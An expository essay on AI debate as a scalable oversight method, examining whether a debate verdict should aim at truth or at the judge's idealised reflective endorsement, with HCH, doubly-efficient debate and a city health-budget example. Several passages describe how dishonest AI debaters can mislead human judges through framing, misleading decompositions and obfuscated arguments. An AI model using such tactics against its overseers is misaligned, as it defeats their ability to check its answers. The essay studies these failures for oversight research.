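# The Judge's Reflective Endorsement as the Target of AI Debate

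## What AI debate is, and two things its verdict could aim at

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for answers to the same question before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, which receives the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts it among the main approaches to that problem.

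Any such method needs an account of what makes a verdict correct. One account is that the judge should pick the true answer. However, many of the questions people would like to put to advanced AI systems are about what to do, and it is far from clear that those questions have answers that are true independently of anyone's judgement. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) used a different standard, which is the answer a person would give after unlimited, unbiased and fully informed reflection, and they presented debate as a way of approximating that answer.

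### Supervising what people cannot check

The case for debate starts from the limits of ordinary training by human feedback. For some tasks, such as sorting images, a person can show the system what to do, and the system learns to copy. Other tasks are beyond the person's own abilities, but the person can recognize good work on sight. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Some tasks are harder still because the output looks fine but has a flaw too subtle for a human reviewer to find. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate*, mentions an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the more current example of an autonomous agent that completes a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, where even an expert would struggle to judge the output directly.

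Askell said in a 2018 talk that human approval works as a reward signal for training weaker systems but works less well as systems pass the human level, because the people giving it can no longer tell whether the system is doing a good job.

Irving and colleagues propose using AI for the criticism as well. A second system can point out a flaw that the reviewer missed. But the alleged flaw may be bogus, and the reviewer may be unable to tell that either, so the first system needs a chance to answer, and the second a chance to reply. The two systems continue this debate until one of them makes a point simple enough for a person to judge. OpenAI compares this to expert witnesses testifying before jurors, who may be able to tell whose argument is better even though they could not have produced the testimony.

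### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater therefore tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

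Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so the rules don't force either debater to lie. In their experiments, though, Irving and colleagues make one debater argue for a wrong answer to see whether lying can win. A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to answer, but it has to persuade the judge that ignorance is justified, since otherwise pleading ignorance would win every time.

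During training, both debaters can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. People do not have to judge every round, because another model can learn to predict human verdicts and supply most of the rewards. After training, a user can ask a question and take the system's opening answer without running the debate. The theory is that a system with enough practice at winning debates will open with the answer that best survives attack.

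The worked example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, she concedes and Bali wins. She may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because abandoning an answer means losing. The debaters never list everything that bears on the choice. The hope is that strong opponents will go straight to the consideration that decides it.

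Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and the reward trains debaters to be honest; otherwise, it trains them to mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even truthful evidence can steer a judge through its framing.

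Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing this baseline and summarizes the experiments that followed. When the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In consultancies between humans, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence and there was no opponent who could bring it back.

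### Truth as the target

All of those comparisons measure accuracy, which requires correct answers that the experimenters know independently of the debate. Such scoring is based on the truth target, the standard by which a debate succeeds when its verdict matches what is true independently of the judge.

The experiment in the 2018 paper fits this standard because each image had a correct answer that didn't depend on the judge's opinion. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two debaters take turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the correct digit, and the other argued for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images.

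Recent work also measures debate by the judge's accuracy, so there is no dispute about what counts as a mistake. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = .068). The reason the models differ is open to argument.

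The truth target fits less well with the judge's task in the 2018 paper, which is to reward the debater who gave the most "true, useful information", because whether information is useful depends on who is using it and for what purpose. In the holiday question, Bali appeals to the judge because they like warmth, and in Irving and Askell's version, one possible move is to remind the judge that they would rather be too hot than too cold. Askell gives a similar example about buying a bicycle. A red road bike beats a blue one that costs $100 less because it is easier to ride on the local hills, and this buyer cares most about the hills. For a buyer who lives somewhere flat, the same debate should go the other way.

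Lucas Perry, the host of Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), pressed Irving on the word "useful", which he thought contained a good deal of unstated ethics. Irving did not dispute this. He said that if the question is what a person, a company or the whole world should do next, "useful" just means the right action. A good debate about that question would have to cover ethics, strategy and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true).

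So from the start the proposal covered value-laden questions, whose answers depend on judgments about what matters and how much, as well as on facts. No one has an answer key for many of these questions. Irving and colleagues left experiments on moral questions with biased judges to future work, and OpenAI's announcement also named value-laden questions as something to test later.

### The judge's own considered answer as the target

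Irving and Askell approach the problem through human values, beginning with why people's direct answers are unreliable. People have cognitive and ethical biases, and they lack specialist knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may take knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than a person can manage. Sometimes the right answer also depends on the community. How much money a player in a trust game should return depends on what that player's community expects, so asking about behaviour in general may get the wrong answer.

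Despite all this, they hold that "the right answer" is still a meaningful idea. They define alignment as the answer the person would give with access to all the knowledge in the world, an arbitrarily long time to think, and someone pointing out the person's biases in a way that helps to avoid them.

Applying this idea to debate gives the endorsement target, under which a debate succeeds when its verdict matches what the judge would conclude after ideal reflection. Ideal reflection means the same judge reasoning with full information, unlimited time and corrected biases. All three conditions need more exact definitions before anyone could use them.

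Irving and Askell call the end state reflective equilibrium, a term from moral philosophy that John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice*. Mandle and Reidy (2015) note in *Reflective equilibrium* that Rawls traced the concept to Nelson Goodman's earlier discussion of how to justify rules of inductive logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that, in Rawls's sense, people adjust their moral judgements and general principles to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until the two agree. Irving and Askell use the term more loosely. Their definition lists obstacles to remove and does not mention the fit between judgements and principles, although Irving partly restores this idea in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he speaks of a conclusion free of inconsistencies.

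Irving and Askell distinguish between training AI systems to identify actions that humans consider good and training them to identify actions that are good in some objective and universal sense, even if most people alive today would disagree. They take no side on whether any action is good in the objective sense. Either way, they argue, this kind of good is "not yet available as a target for AI training", because training needs data and data about values come from people.

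On its own, that practical reason is weaker than it seems, because the idealised judge's conclusion is not available either. Irving concedes in the interview that no single human can think for that long and that researchers have no access to the result. But the endorsement target does start from the judge's actual responses, which researchers have, and it describes improvements to them that people can already make on a small scale, such as telling someone about a bias they would rather not have or giving them a fact they lacked. It is much harder to say what the first small step towards an objective good would be, unless one assumes that better reflection leads there.

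The choice of target matters in practice because, as Irving and Askell write in the same paper, any alignment scheme is both an algorithm for training AI systems and a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned. In debate, the algorithm is the game with its rewards, and the implied definition is roughly "whatever answer wins before this judge when both sides play as well as possible". A developer who trains a system by debate has therefore taken a position on what the right answer is, perhaps without noticing. Irving says in the interview that the aim is to compress the vague notion of a human thinking for a very long time into something that can run as a machine-learning algorithm. He calls whether the compressed version gives the same answers as the long reflection a complicated question, partly empirical and partly theoretical.

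Irving and Askell include the remark about definitions among their worries, under the heading of a lack of philosophical clarity. They do not expect real people to conform to any philosophically consistent notion of values, and they warn that the concept of reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to actual human judgement. They hope debate can work without that consistency. An argument can convince a judge who relies on heuristics, intuition and emotion, though they admit it is not obvious that the method works in that setting.

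*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still uses a better-informed version of the human overseer as the standard. It describes the aim of amplified oversight, of which debate is the prototypical example, as human feedback as good as the human could give if they understood all of the reasons behind the AI system's output. The improvement centres on understanding the system's reasons, which is narrower than unlimited reflection on every relevant matter.

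Irving did not present truth and endorsement as rivals. The 2019 paper defines alignment by reflection, but a few paragraphs later it still hypothesizes that optimal play in debate results in true, useful answers. When Perry asked him whether reflective equilibrium tends to lead people to the truth, Irving said yes, then added, "That is an assumption." He also said he would not trust reflective equilibrium if it recommended locking in humanity's present values on the grounds that they are so good. This is slightly awkward for a defender of the endorsement target. Either the reflection behind such a recommendation was not ideal, or Irving is judging its outcome by some other standard. His own response is caution, and he says debaters should be able to win by showing that a question is too dangerous to decide yet.

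### A city's health budget

Suppose a city has a fixed sum to spend on health. It can pay for costly treatments that will save a few people's lives, or for minor relief, say from seasonal allergies, for many people. Alice argues for the treatments, Bob argues for the relief, and a city official judges. Suppose the official also has a factual question, which is whether more than half of the patients who received the costly treatments in trials so far survived for five years.

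On the survival question, the two targets should agree. If Bob misreports the trials, Alice can quote the relevant line and the official can look it up. If the records are sound and reflection follows the evidence, an idealised official who has read every record and has no stake in the result would give the true answer. If the verdict contradicted the trials, supporters of both targets would call it a mistake and cite the same evidence.

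The budget question also involves many facts, such as prices, side effects and the number of people with allergies, which the debaters can dispute in the same way. But even if they come to agree on every figure, Alice can still say that no amount of relief from sneezing makes up for a death. Bob can reply that the city accepts a few extra deaths for the sake of many small conveniences whenever it raises a speed limit. The official still has to decide how much each of these things matters, which can't be looked up.

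Some value-laden questions are easier than the budget question. Askell gives the example of choosing between giving a family medicine and giving it books. People put necessary health care ahead of mild entertainment, so a system that has learned this reason can skip similar questions. The budget question has no such shortcut because both options concern health, but it does involve only one judge. Irving and Askell also focus mainly on one person's values, because the problem is hard enough for one person. They expect some disagreements between people to remain even after ideal reflection.

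A supporter of the truth target could say there is a fact about which use of the money is better, whatever the official would think. The official's ideal conclusion might then be mistaken, and a verdict for Alice could be correct by the truth target and wrong by the endorsement target. Or the supporter could say there is no such fact, in which case the truth target provides no standard for the verdict. The endorsement target still provides one, as long as the official would settle on an answer after hearing every argument and shedding every bias.

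## How the idealised verdict can be defined

To use the endorsement target, someone has to specify who does the official's ideal reflection, what help they get, how long they have, and what counts as the result. AI safety researchers have worked with at least four versions of this reflection. All of them extend ordinary human judgement, but in different ways, so they can lead to different verdicts on the health budget.

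### One person who keeps thinking

The simplest definition, given informally by Irving and Askell, is the verdict the judge would reach with all the relevant knowledge, as much time to think as the question needed, and someone to point out biases.

Let v(t) be the answer the official would give if they stopped after t years. The idealised verdict is the answer that v(t) equals from some time onward. If the official alternated forever between the treatments and the allergy relief, there would be no idealised verdict.

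This version is attractive because the official can learn. Someone who has spent ten years on the ethics of rationing can use ideas in year eleven that they lacked at the start. However, nobody has ever thought for a thousand years, so someone would have to stipulate what the official remembers, whom they talk to and what keeps them sane, and the verdict may depend on those details. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, similarly objected in a forum discussion that it isn't really clear what it means for a human to think for 10,000 years.

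### Many copies of one person

Christiano's own proposal, from 2016, is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can pass parts of his question to a copy of himself, who can pass smaller parts to further copies, and so on. The verdict is the original Hugh's final answer. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. In an earlier version of the idea, the person spends a few days on each question and can also use normal tools such as programming, experiments and conversation.

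HCH needs a further condition to pick out a single answer. H(Q, f) is Hugh's answer to question Q when his machine answers according to the function f. HCH is then a function f for which f(Q) = H(Q, f) for every Q. This equation can have many solutions or none. Every f is a solution if Hugh just repeats the machine's answer to the same question, and there is no solution if he always contradicts that answer on yes-or-no questions. One fix is to define HCH in levels. Hugh answers alone at level 0, and at each higher level he consults the Hugh one level down. The number of levels then becomes part of the definition.

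If each copy in the HCH tree asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains more than a million copies. If each copy works for a day, together they do about 3,000 years of work. So HCH can contain as much thinking as one very long reflection, although each copy thinks only briefly.

Whether the two amount to the same thing depends on whether people can break hard questions into pieces small enough for short-lived workers, an idea known as factored cognition. HCH depends on a strong form of it, because Hugh has to find the right breakdown himself. Debate may need only a weaker form, in which the AI debaters find the breakdown and people check it. Christiano said in the same forum discussion that one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, but we don't know whether it will.

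A weaker claim, that a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as one expert, would be enough for the question about five-year survival. It isn't enough for the budget question, because two equally capable officials can weigh deaths and allergies differently. The endorsement target requires the team to reach this official's verdict, which capability alone doesn't guarantee.

Christiano also defined versions of HCH that someone could build, for example by replacing the perfect imitation of Hugh with an algorithm's prediction of what Hugh would say. These versions can't be more capable than the algorithm, and he thought it unclear whether they would still reflect Hugh's judgement. He thought the system would be less capable, but more likely to serve Hugh's interests, if Hugh were wary of what the machine told him.

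HCH is easy to confuse with an earlier proposal of Christiano's, which used indirect normativity. This term, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing the values down. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) set out a precise goal of this type. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise specification that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

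HCH produces an answer to one question, which the city can compare with other advice or ignore, whereas the 2012 proposal produces a goal that would have to cover everything the system might do. HCH is therefore closer to a debate verdict, which also concerns one question at a time.

### Instructions that call on human judgement

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats the right answer to a question x as the output of a long computation. M is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and O is an "oracle", which someone following M can query without knowing how it works. O represents human judgement and other outside information, such as search results and sensor readings. The right answer, M^O(x), is the result of following M on x and consulting O wherever the instructions call for it.

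They aim to show that a debate can check a computation like this with very little human judgement, and they do not offer M^O(x) as a theory of ideal reflection. But proving that debate finds the right answer requires defining the right answer, and they define it as M^O(x).

The main example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgement, so that query goes to O, which represents the human judge. The right answer is whatever the whole procedure would produce if a human had made every such judgement, even if no human ever makes most of them.

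People don't always give the same answer to the same query, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow O to be random. The right answer is "yes" if M^O(x) is yes with probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3. They also need a stability condition on M, because small changes in O's answers can add up over a long computation. If following M would lead to the treatments 55% of the time, the budget question falls between the thresholds and has no right answer under this definition.

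It also matters whose judgement O represents. In the caffeine example, a disputed judgement goes to several human raters, and the result depends on the fraction who agree. That is reasonable for judging methodological flaws. For the endorsement target, though, O would have to represent the city official's judgement, since a panel of raters might weigh deaths and allergies quite differently from the official.

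The instructions can come from the researcher, as in the caffeine example, or from a debater, who proposes a plan and argues for it step by step. In the debater's case, M is just the instruction to check that each step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. The people behind O need to recognise a good method but don't have to invent one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this model has limits. Their theorems apply when a human could have verified the answer by reading the whole transcript of the computation, but very powerful systems may do things for which no readable transcript exists. They also say that human judgement is fallible, and they leave open what happens when O answers some queries incorrectly. What counts as an incorrect answer is clear enough when the query is about a flaw in a caffeine trial. But when the query is how much a death matters, we can call the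 official's answer incorrect only by comparing it with the answer of a better version of the official, which a definition of ideal reflection was meant to supply.

### An overseer who understands the AI's reasons

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an ideal overseer who understands all of the AI system's reasons for an output and has unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The second condition brings this standard close to that of a single person thinking for a long time. Without it, an overseer could understand all the system's reasons and still choose badly because they were tired.

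The standard is a less ambitious form of what the paper calls informed oversight. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and always "correctly endorsed" those outputs. Amplified oversight requires this for one input and output at a time. The word "correctly" could fit either target, but elsewhere the paper describes biased decisions as ones that "upon deeper reflection, humans would not endorse", which is closer to the endorsement target.

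This is still the main statement of the Google DeepMind safety team's approach. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call it the best place to read their overarching vision. Other work from the company uses the term "amplified oversight" more loosely. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe it as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts, with no mention of an idealised human.

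Their experiments are still relevant to what it would take to understand a system's reasons. People checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its explanation, its confidence and its own label, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. So people can be given an AI system's reasons without understanding them, and being given those reasons may even discourage them from thinking for themselves. Jain and colleagues could detect the over-reliance because the task had correct answers. It would be harder to detect on the budget question.

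The table sets the definitions side by side, with the city official as the person whose judgement counts.

| Definition | Who reflects | With what help | For how long | What counts as the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long thinker | The official | All relevant knowledge, and someone to point out biases | No limit | The answer the official settles on |
| HCH | The official and many copies | Answers from the copies | Briefly for each copy, but very long in total | The answer of the copy at the top |
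| M^O(x) | Whoever answers the queries to O | Written instructions, searches and measurements | As many steps as M takes | Yes or no |
| Amplified oversight | The official, as overseer | An understanding of the AI's reasons | No limit | Feedback on one AI output |

### Judges who lack the concepts

HCH and M^O(x) both build a long reflection out of short judgements. One objection is that short judgements may never add up to an idea that the judge doesn't have. A critic writing as bhauth raised it with Rohin Shah in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024).

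In bhauth's example, an inventor shows a boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An employee objects that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss doesn't know the physics behind this. The inventor plugs a device into the box, the device runs, and the boss is convinced.

Shah replied that the employee could keep breaking the claim down until it rested on an experiment the boss could run. He thought that in doubly-efficient debate, the two sides would dispute which conclusion the boss would reach after long thought. This goes a little further than the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which discusses solutions that extensive human reflection could verify. People can often verify an answer they would never have reached. But Shah's reading is the one that ties M^O(x) to the endorsement target.

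bhauth didn't think the breakdown would work. To get from a practical number of experiments to a conclusion about every possible machine, the boss needs abstractions such as potential energy and entropy. Without them he would have to consider each type of machine separately.

Shah agreed about the abstractions but didn't see why this mattered, since debate is meant to give good oversight without the judge having to understand the whole argument. The employee could split the argument into four claims: energy is conserved, electricity is a form of energy, the box has no infinite source of energy, and these three facts together rule out endless electricity. The inventor has to dispute at least one, and the debate continues on that claim alone. bhauth then asked what happens if the boss says "What is energy?" and nobody can explain it to him.

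Shah assumed that the gap between debaters and judge would be small enough for the judge to understand the concepts, given arbitrary amounts of time and explanation. He would also want to align AI systems in stages so that the gap stays small. bhauth answered that gaps too large for this already exist between people. Shah replied that human disagreements get nothing like the unlimited time and explanation that were central to his claim.

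Shah seems right about the actual boss, who can pick a winner on a narrow point without following everything else, but this doesn't carry over to the definition of the target. A single person thinking for a long time can start without knowing what energy is, spend two years learning physics, and then judge the box. In M^O(x), each query is separate, so if the person answering doesn't have the concept of energy, even a million queries about it will get uninformed answers. M could include a physics lesson in every query, but only as much as fits in one query.

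The copies in HCH face the same limit, but on time instead of length. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* proposes as a test case a system of copies of a starting agent that run for at most one cumulative day. More copies will help with a concept that takes a month to learn only if they can divide up the learning.

Some evidence suggests that small steps can make unfamiliar concepts harder to convey. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which humans played both debaters and judges. The researchers chose short physics problems partly because these need concepts that confuse the judge. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour didn't reliably find the right answer.

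Barnes and colleagues then made the debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time. But referring precisely to an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters is very difficult, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. Letting the honest debater question separate copies of the opponent seemed to help. These results count against the idea that a long reflection can be divided into small steps without harm, but they don't refute Shah's assumption about unlimited explanation, because the judges had limited time.

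Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that an AI system may act on statistical patterns, or on concepts learned from experience that have no short description. It holds that oversight should still take such reasons into account, but its brief discussion doesn't explain how. People have knowledge like this too. An official who has cared for a dying relative may weigh the treatments differently as a result, but may be unable to write down what they learned in a way that would affect a copy the same way.

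### The health budget under each definition

Suppose the city's money can either save five people or relieve 200,000 people of their allergies for a season. The output of M^O(x) depends heavily on how someone writes the instructions, M. In one version, the official says whether relieving 1,000 people would be worth more than saving one life, then 2,000, and so on until the answer is yes. If that happens at 30,000, five lives are worth relief for 150,000 people. The city can relieve 200,000, so the output is the allergy relief.

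In another version of M, the official answers only one question, whether any number of relieved allergies could be worth a life. If the official says no, the output is the treatments. The same person could sincerely give both sets of answers, since it is easy to name a figure when pressed for one and to reject the trade when asked about it in principle. The two versions of M therefore lead to opposite right answers, even with the same question and the same O.

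Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their physics debates, where dishonest debaters would break a problem down in the wrong way and then make individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. The experimenters could see that the breakdown was misleading, but for the budget, it isn't obvious which version of M is misleading.

A single long thinker would remember giving both answers and would have to address the conflict. They might decide that the 30,000 figure was a guess made under pressure, or that the principle was a slogan they had never acted on. The Hugh at the top of HCH could also notice the conflict if both answers reached him, but he would have little time to resolve it and would rely on reports from copies who all started with his outlook.

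That could lead to different verdicts. Say the official starts out favouring the allergy relief, and would change their mind only after a year of talking to patients. The long thinker ends up choosing the treatments, but HCH may stay with the relief, because no copy ever has that year. Over centuries, though, the long thinker might also come to hold views that today's official would find repellent. HCH offers some protection against this, because every copy starts again from the official as they are now, so the difference in verdicts doesn't by itself show that HCH is wrong.

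The definitions can also disagree when the official lacks relevant facts. Plain HCH adds no new information, so if the official has never seen the trial records, adding more copies won't reveal how many patients survived. With M^O(x), the instructions can include a search for the records.

Under amplified oversight, the relevant facts are those behind the AI system's output. Suppose the system recommends the allergy relief and has never seen an unpublished trial in which the treatments worked far better than expected. An official who understood all the system's reasons and reflected without limit could reasonably approve, but one who knew everything relevant to the decision would have read the trial and might choose the treatments. Shah accepted a limit of this kind in his exchange with bhauth, saying that debate aims for "the best answer given the AI's knowledge, not the true answer".

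### What each definition leaves open

None of the definitions specifies who the starting person should be. Christiano hoped that buildable versions of HCH would be aligned with a person's enlightened judgement, at least when that person is suitably prudent and wise. The choice of person therefore matters a lot, because a million copies of a careless official may be as careless as the original. Under M^O(x), the choice is between one person and a pool of raters. Under amplified oversight, the starting person is presumably whoever the developer has asked to give feedback. Even after choosing the official, someone has to choose a date, because the official may have had different priorities last year.

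A phrase like "all relevant knowledge" also leaves open what is relevant and how the official will learn it. A week on a hospital ward would give the official information, as a table of survival rates would, but it may also put emotional pressure on them. A week with people who can't sleep or work because of their allergies might push them the other way. The equivalent choice for HCH is whether the copies can use a library or only consult each other, and for M^O(x) it is which searches and measurements O includes.

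A definition must also specify how far reflection may change the person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists risk aversion and short-sightedness among the human biases that could affect feedback. Suppose one treatment is certain to save three people and another has a one-in-ten chance of saving forty. The second saves four people on average, but the official prefers the first. If that preference is a bias, the idealised official should choose the gamble. If it is part of what the official values, correcting it would replace their verdict with someone else's. The paper suggests avoiding situations that produce extreme bias, or using a model of human behaviour to infer what the person really prefers from a biased response. Both approaches require someone to decide in advance which of the official's tendencies are biases. HCH has no built-in correction of this kind, so a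 bias that all the copies share could survive at every level.

The stopping rule is clearest for M^O(x), which ends when the instructions run out, though whoever writes M decides when that is. HCH needs a fixed number of levels and a time limit for each copy. The single long thinker and the ideal overseer have no stopping rule. If the official would favour the allergy relief in year 2, the treatments from year 5 to year 40, and the relief again after that, a ten-year limit and a fifty-year limit give opposite verdicts. Without any limit, the verdict is the answer the official reaches and never changes again, and someone watching in year 40 could not tell whether the official had reached it.

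## How a short debate is supposed to reach the idealised verdict

Every definition of the idealised verdict involves far more thinking than a judge does during a debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted the judges in their experiments to read a debate and decide within ten minutes. Supporters of the endorsement target therefore need a reason to expect ten minutes with a debate to lead the city official to the same answer as years of reflection.

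### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues picture everything relevant to a question as a tree. An answer sits at the root, the arguments for it branch off, each argument branches into possible replies, and so on. Whether the answer is right depends on the whole tree, which may be far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it. The central inference is that a path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree.

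This works because both debaters want to win. If Bob had a better reply to Alice's argument, he would have used it, so the official can infer that the replies he passed over were no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. An amateur can't work out the best opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game. If both players are strong, the result is evidence about the opening.

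The idea can be written as a formula. Let H be the judge, who reads the question q and the debate and either accepts or rejects Alice's answer. If each debater makes one statement, Alice's answer wins when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Alice can win a debate of one statement each if she can make some statement x that leads the judge to accept her answer whatever reply y Bob gives. Longer debates continue the alternation: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where H means that the judge accepts Alice's answer to question q. Alice's turns have ∃ ("there exists") because she needs only one good move, while Bob's have ∀ ("for all") because her move has to work against anything he could say.

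Irving and colleagues then replace the human judge with a fast computer program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If one debater proposes solutions, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check quickly. With two opposing debaters and enough turns, it can answer every question in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

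Their example is counting prime numbers, but the same method could count the allergy sufferers on a city register of a million people. Bob states the total and the number in each half of the register. If the total is wrong, the number for at least one half must be wrong too. Alice picks a wrong half, and Bob has to split it again. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single person, and the official checks that person's medical record. The official can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and reading one record.

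The exact claim is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a fast judge so that perfect play solves it. The judge is therefore designed to suit the problem, whereas the city has to work with the official it has. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. They think it indicates that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they say it is an empirical question whether people reach that level.

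If H is the official, the formula picks out an answer to the budget question, which is whatever wins under perfect play. But the theorem doesn't prove that the official would reach this answer after ideal reflection. In the register example, the right answer follows from the individual records by addition. To meet the endorsement target for the budget, someone would have to show that the official's ideal verdict follows from their short judgements in a similarly reliable way.

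### When the best line of argument isn't representative

Suppose Alice has two possible arguments for the treatments, and Bob has two possible replies to each. The table shows how strongly the official supports the treatments after hearing one argument and one reply to it. The treatments win if support ends above 0.5.

| Alice's argument | Support after Bob's weaker reply | Support after Bob's stronger reply |
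|---|---|---|
| 1. No amount of relief from sneezing makes up for a death | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2. The treatments pay for themselves, because survivors return to work | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Bob will always choose the stronger reply, so the first argument is worth 0.55 to Alice and the second is worth 0.20. She uses the first, and the treatments win with 0.55. But an official who weighed all four outcomes equally would end up at about 0.41 and reject the treatments.

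Ignoring the second argument would be right if Alice were trying to prove a theorem, since one valid proof is enough and failed proofs of the same theorem don't count against it. But Bob's stronger reply to the second argument might be that survivors need expensive care for the rest of their lives. An idealised official would take that cost of the treatments into account whether or not Alice claims they pay for themselves. Equal weighting isn't clearly right either, since a good option could lose support just because somebody made a bad argument for it.

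Bob could also mention the cost of care in reply to the first argument. In the formula, y covers everything he could say, so if this reply would have brought support below 0.5, the first argument's value could not have been 0.55. The example therefore works only if Bob's point is less persuasive as a reply to the first argument, perhaps because the official thinks he is changing the subject, or if he needs to make several points together and has room for only one.

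*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple model called a feature debate to show that the lack of room can matter a lot. The world is a list of features, some of which determine the answer to the question. Debaters take turns revealing features and can't lie about them. The judge updates correctly on each one but considers only a fixed number. In one version, each feature is an independent piece of evidence that adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, a measure of belief. Both debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. The judge's final error is then the difference between the total evidence each side had no time to present.

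Suppose also that the official's values are additive, and that Alice has three considerations for the treatments worth 3 points each, while Bob has twenty for the allergy relief worth 1 point each. If each side gets three statements, the treatments win 9 to 3. If the official heard everything, the relief would win 20 to 9. So short debates favour the side whose case rests on a few large considerations. This could be a systematic problem for options like the allergy relief, which give small benefits to many people.

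Irving and colleagues recognised that many judgements require combining different lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They replied that one debater can summarise all the evidence, and the other can challenge any part of that summary. Bob could say that he has twenty considerations worth 1 point each, against 9 points for the treatments. If he has exaggerated one, Alice challenges it, and the official only has to judge whether that consideration is worth a point.

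They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine through a simple operation like addition, but that it's unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general. When a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence, they would also have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge. A debater may also need to combine evidence using a method the judge doesn't understand, and it might be impossible to convince the judge that the method is sound.

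Values often don't combine by addition. If most of the allergy relief would go to the city's richest districts, the official might discount all twenty of Bob's considerations at once. Every entry in his summary could be reasonable and the total could still be wrong. Alice would then have to challenge how he combined them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe a rule that allows this. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given the claims made so far, and the debaters can choose to argue about it. But the official then has to decide how their own values fit together, which is much of what ideal reflection was supposed to work out.

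### Flaws that neither debater can find

The inference from one path to the whole tree also assumes that if Alice's case has a flaw, Bob can find it. Barnes and Christiano found that this assumption often fails in their debates about physics problems. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither debater knows which one is wrong, even though both know the conclusion is.

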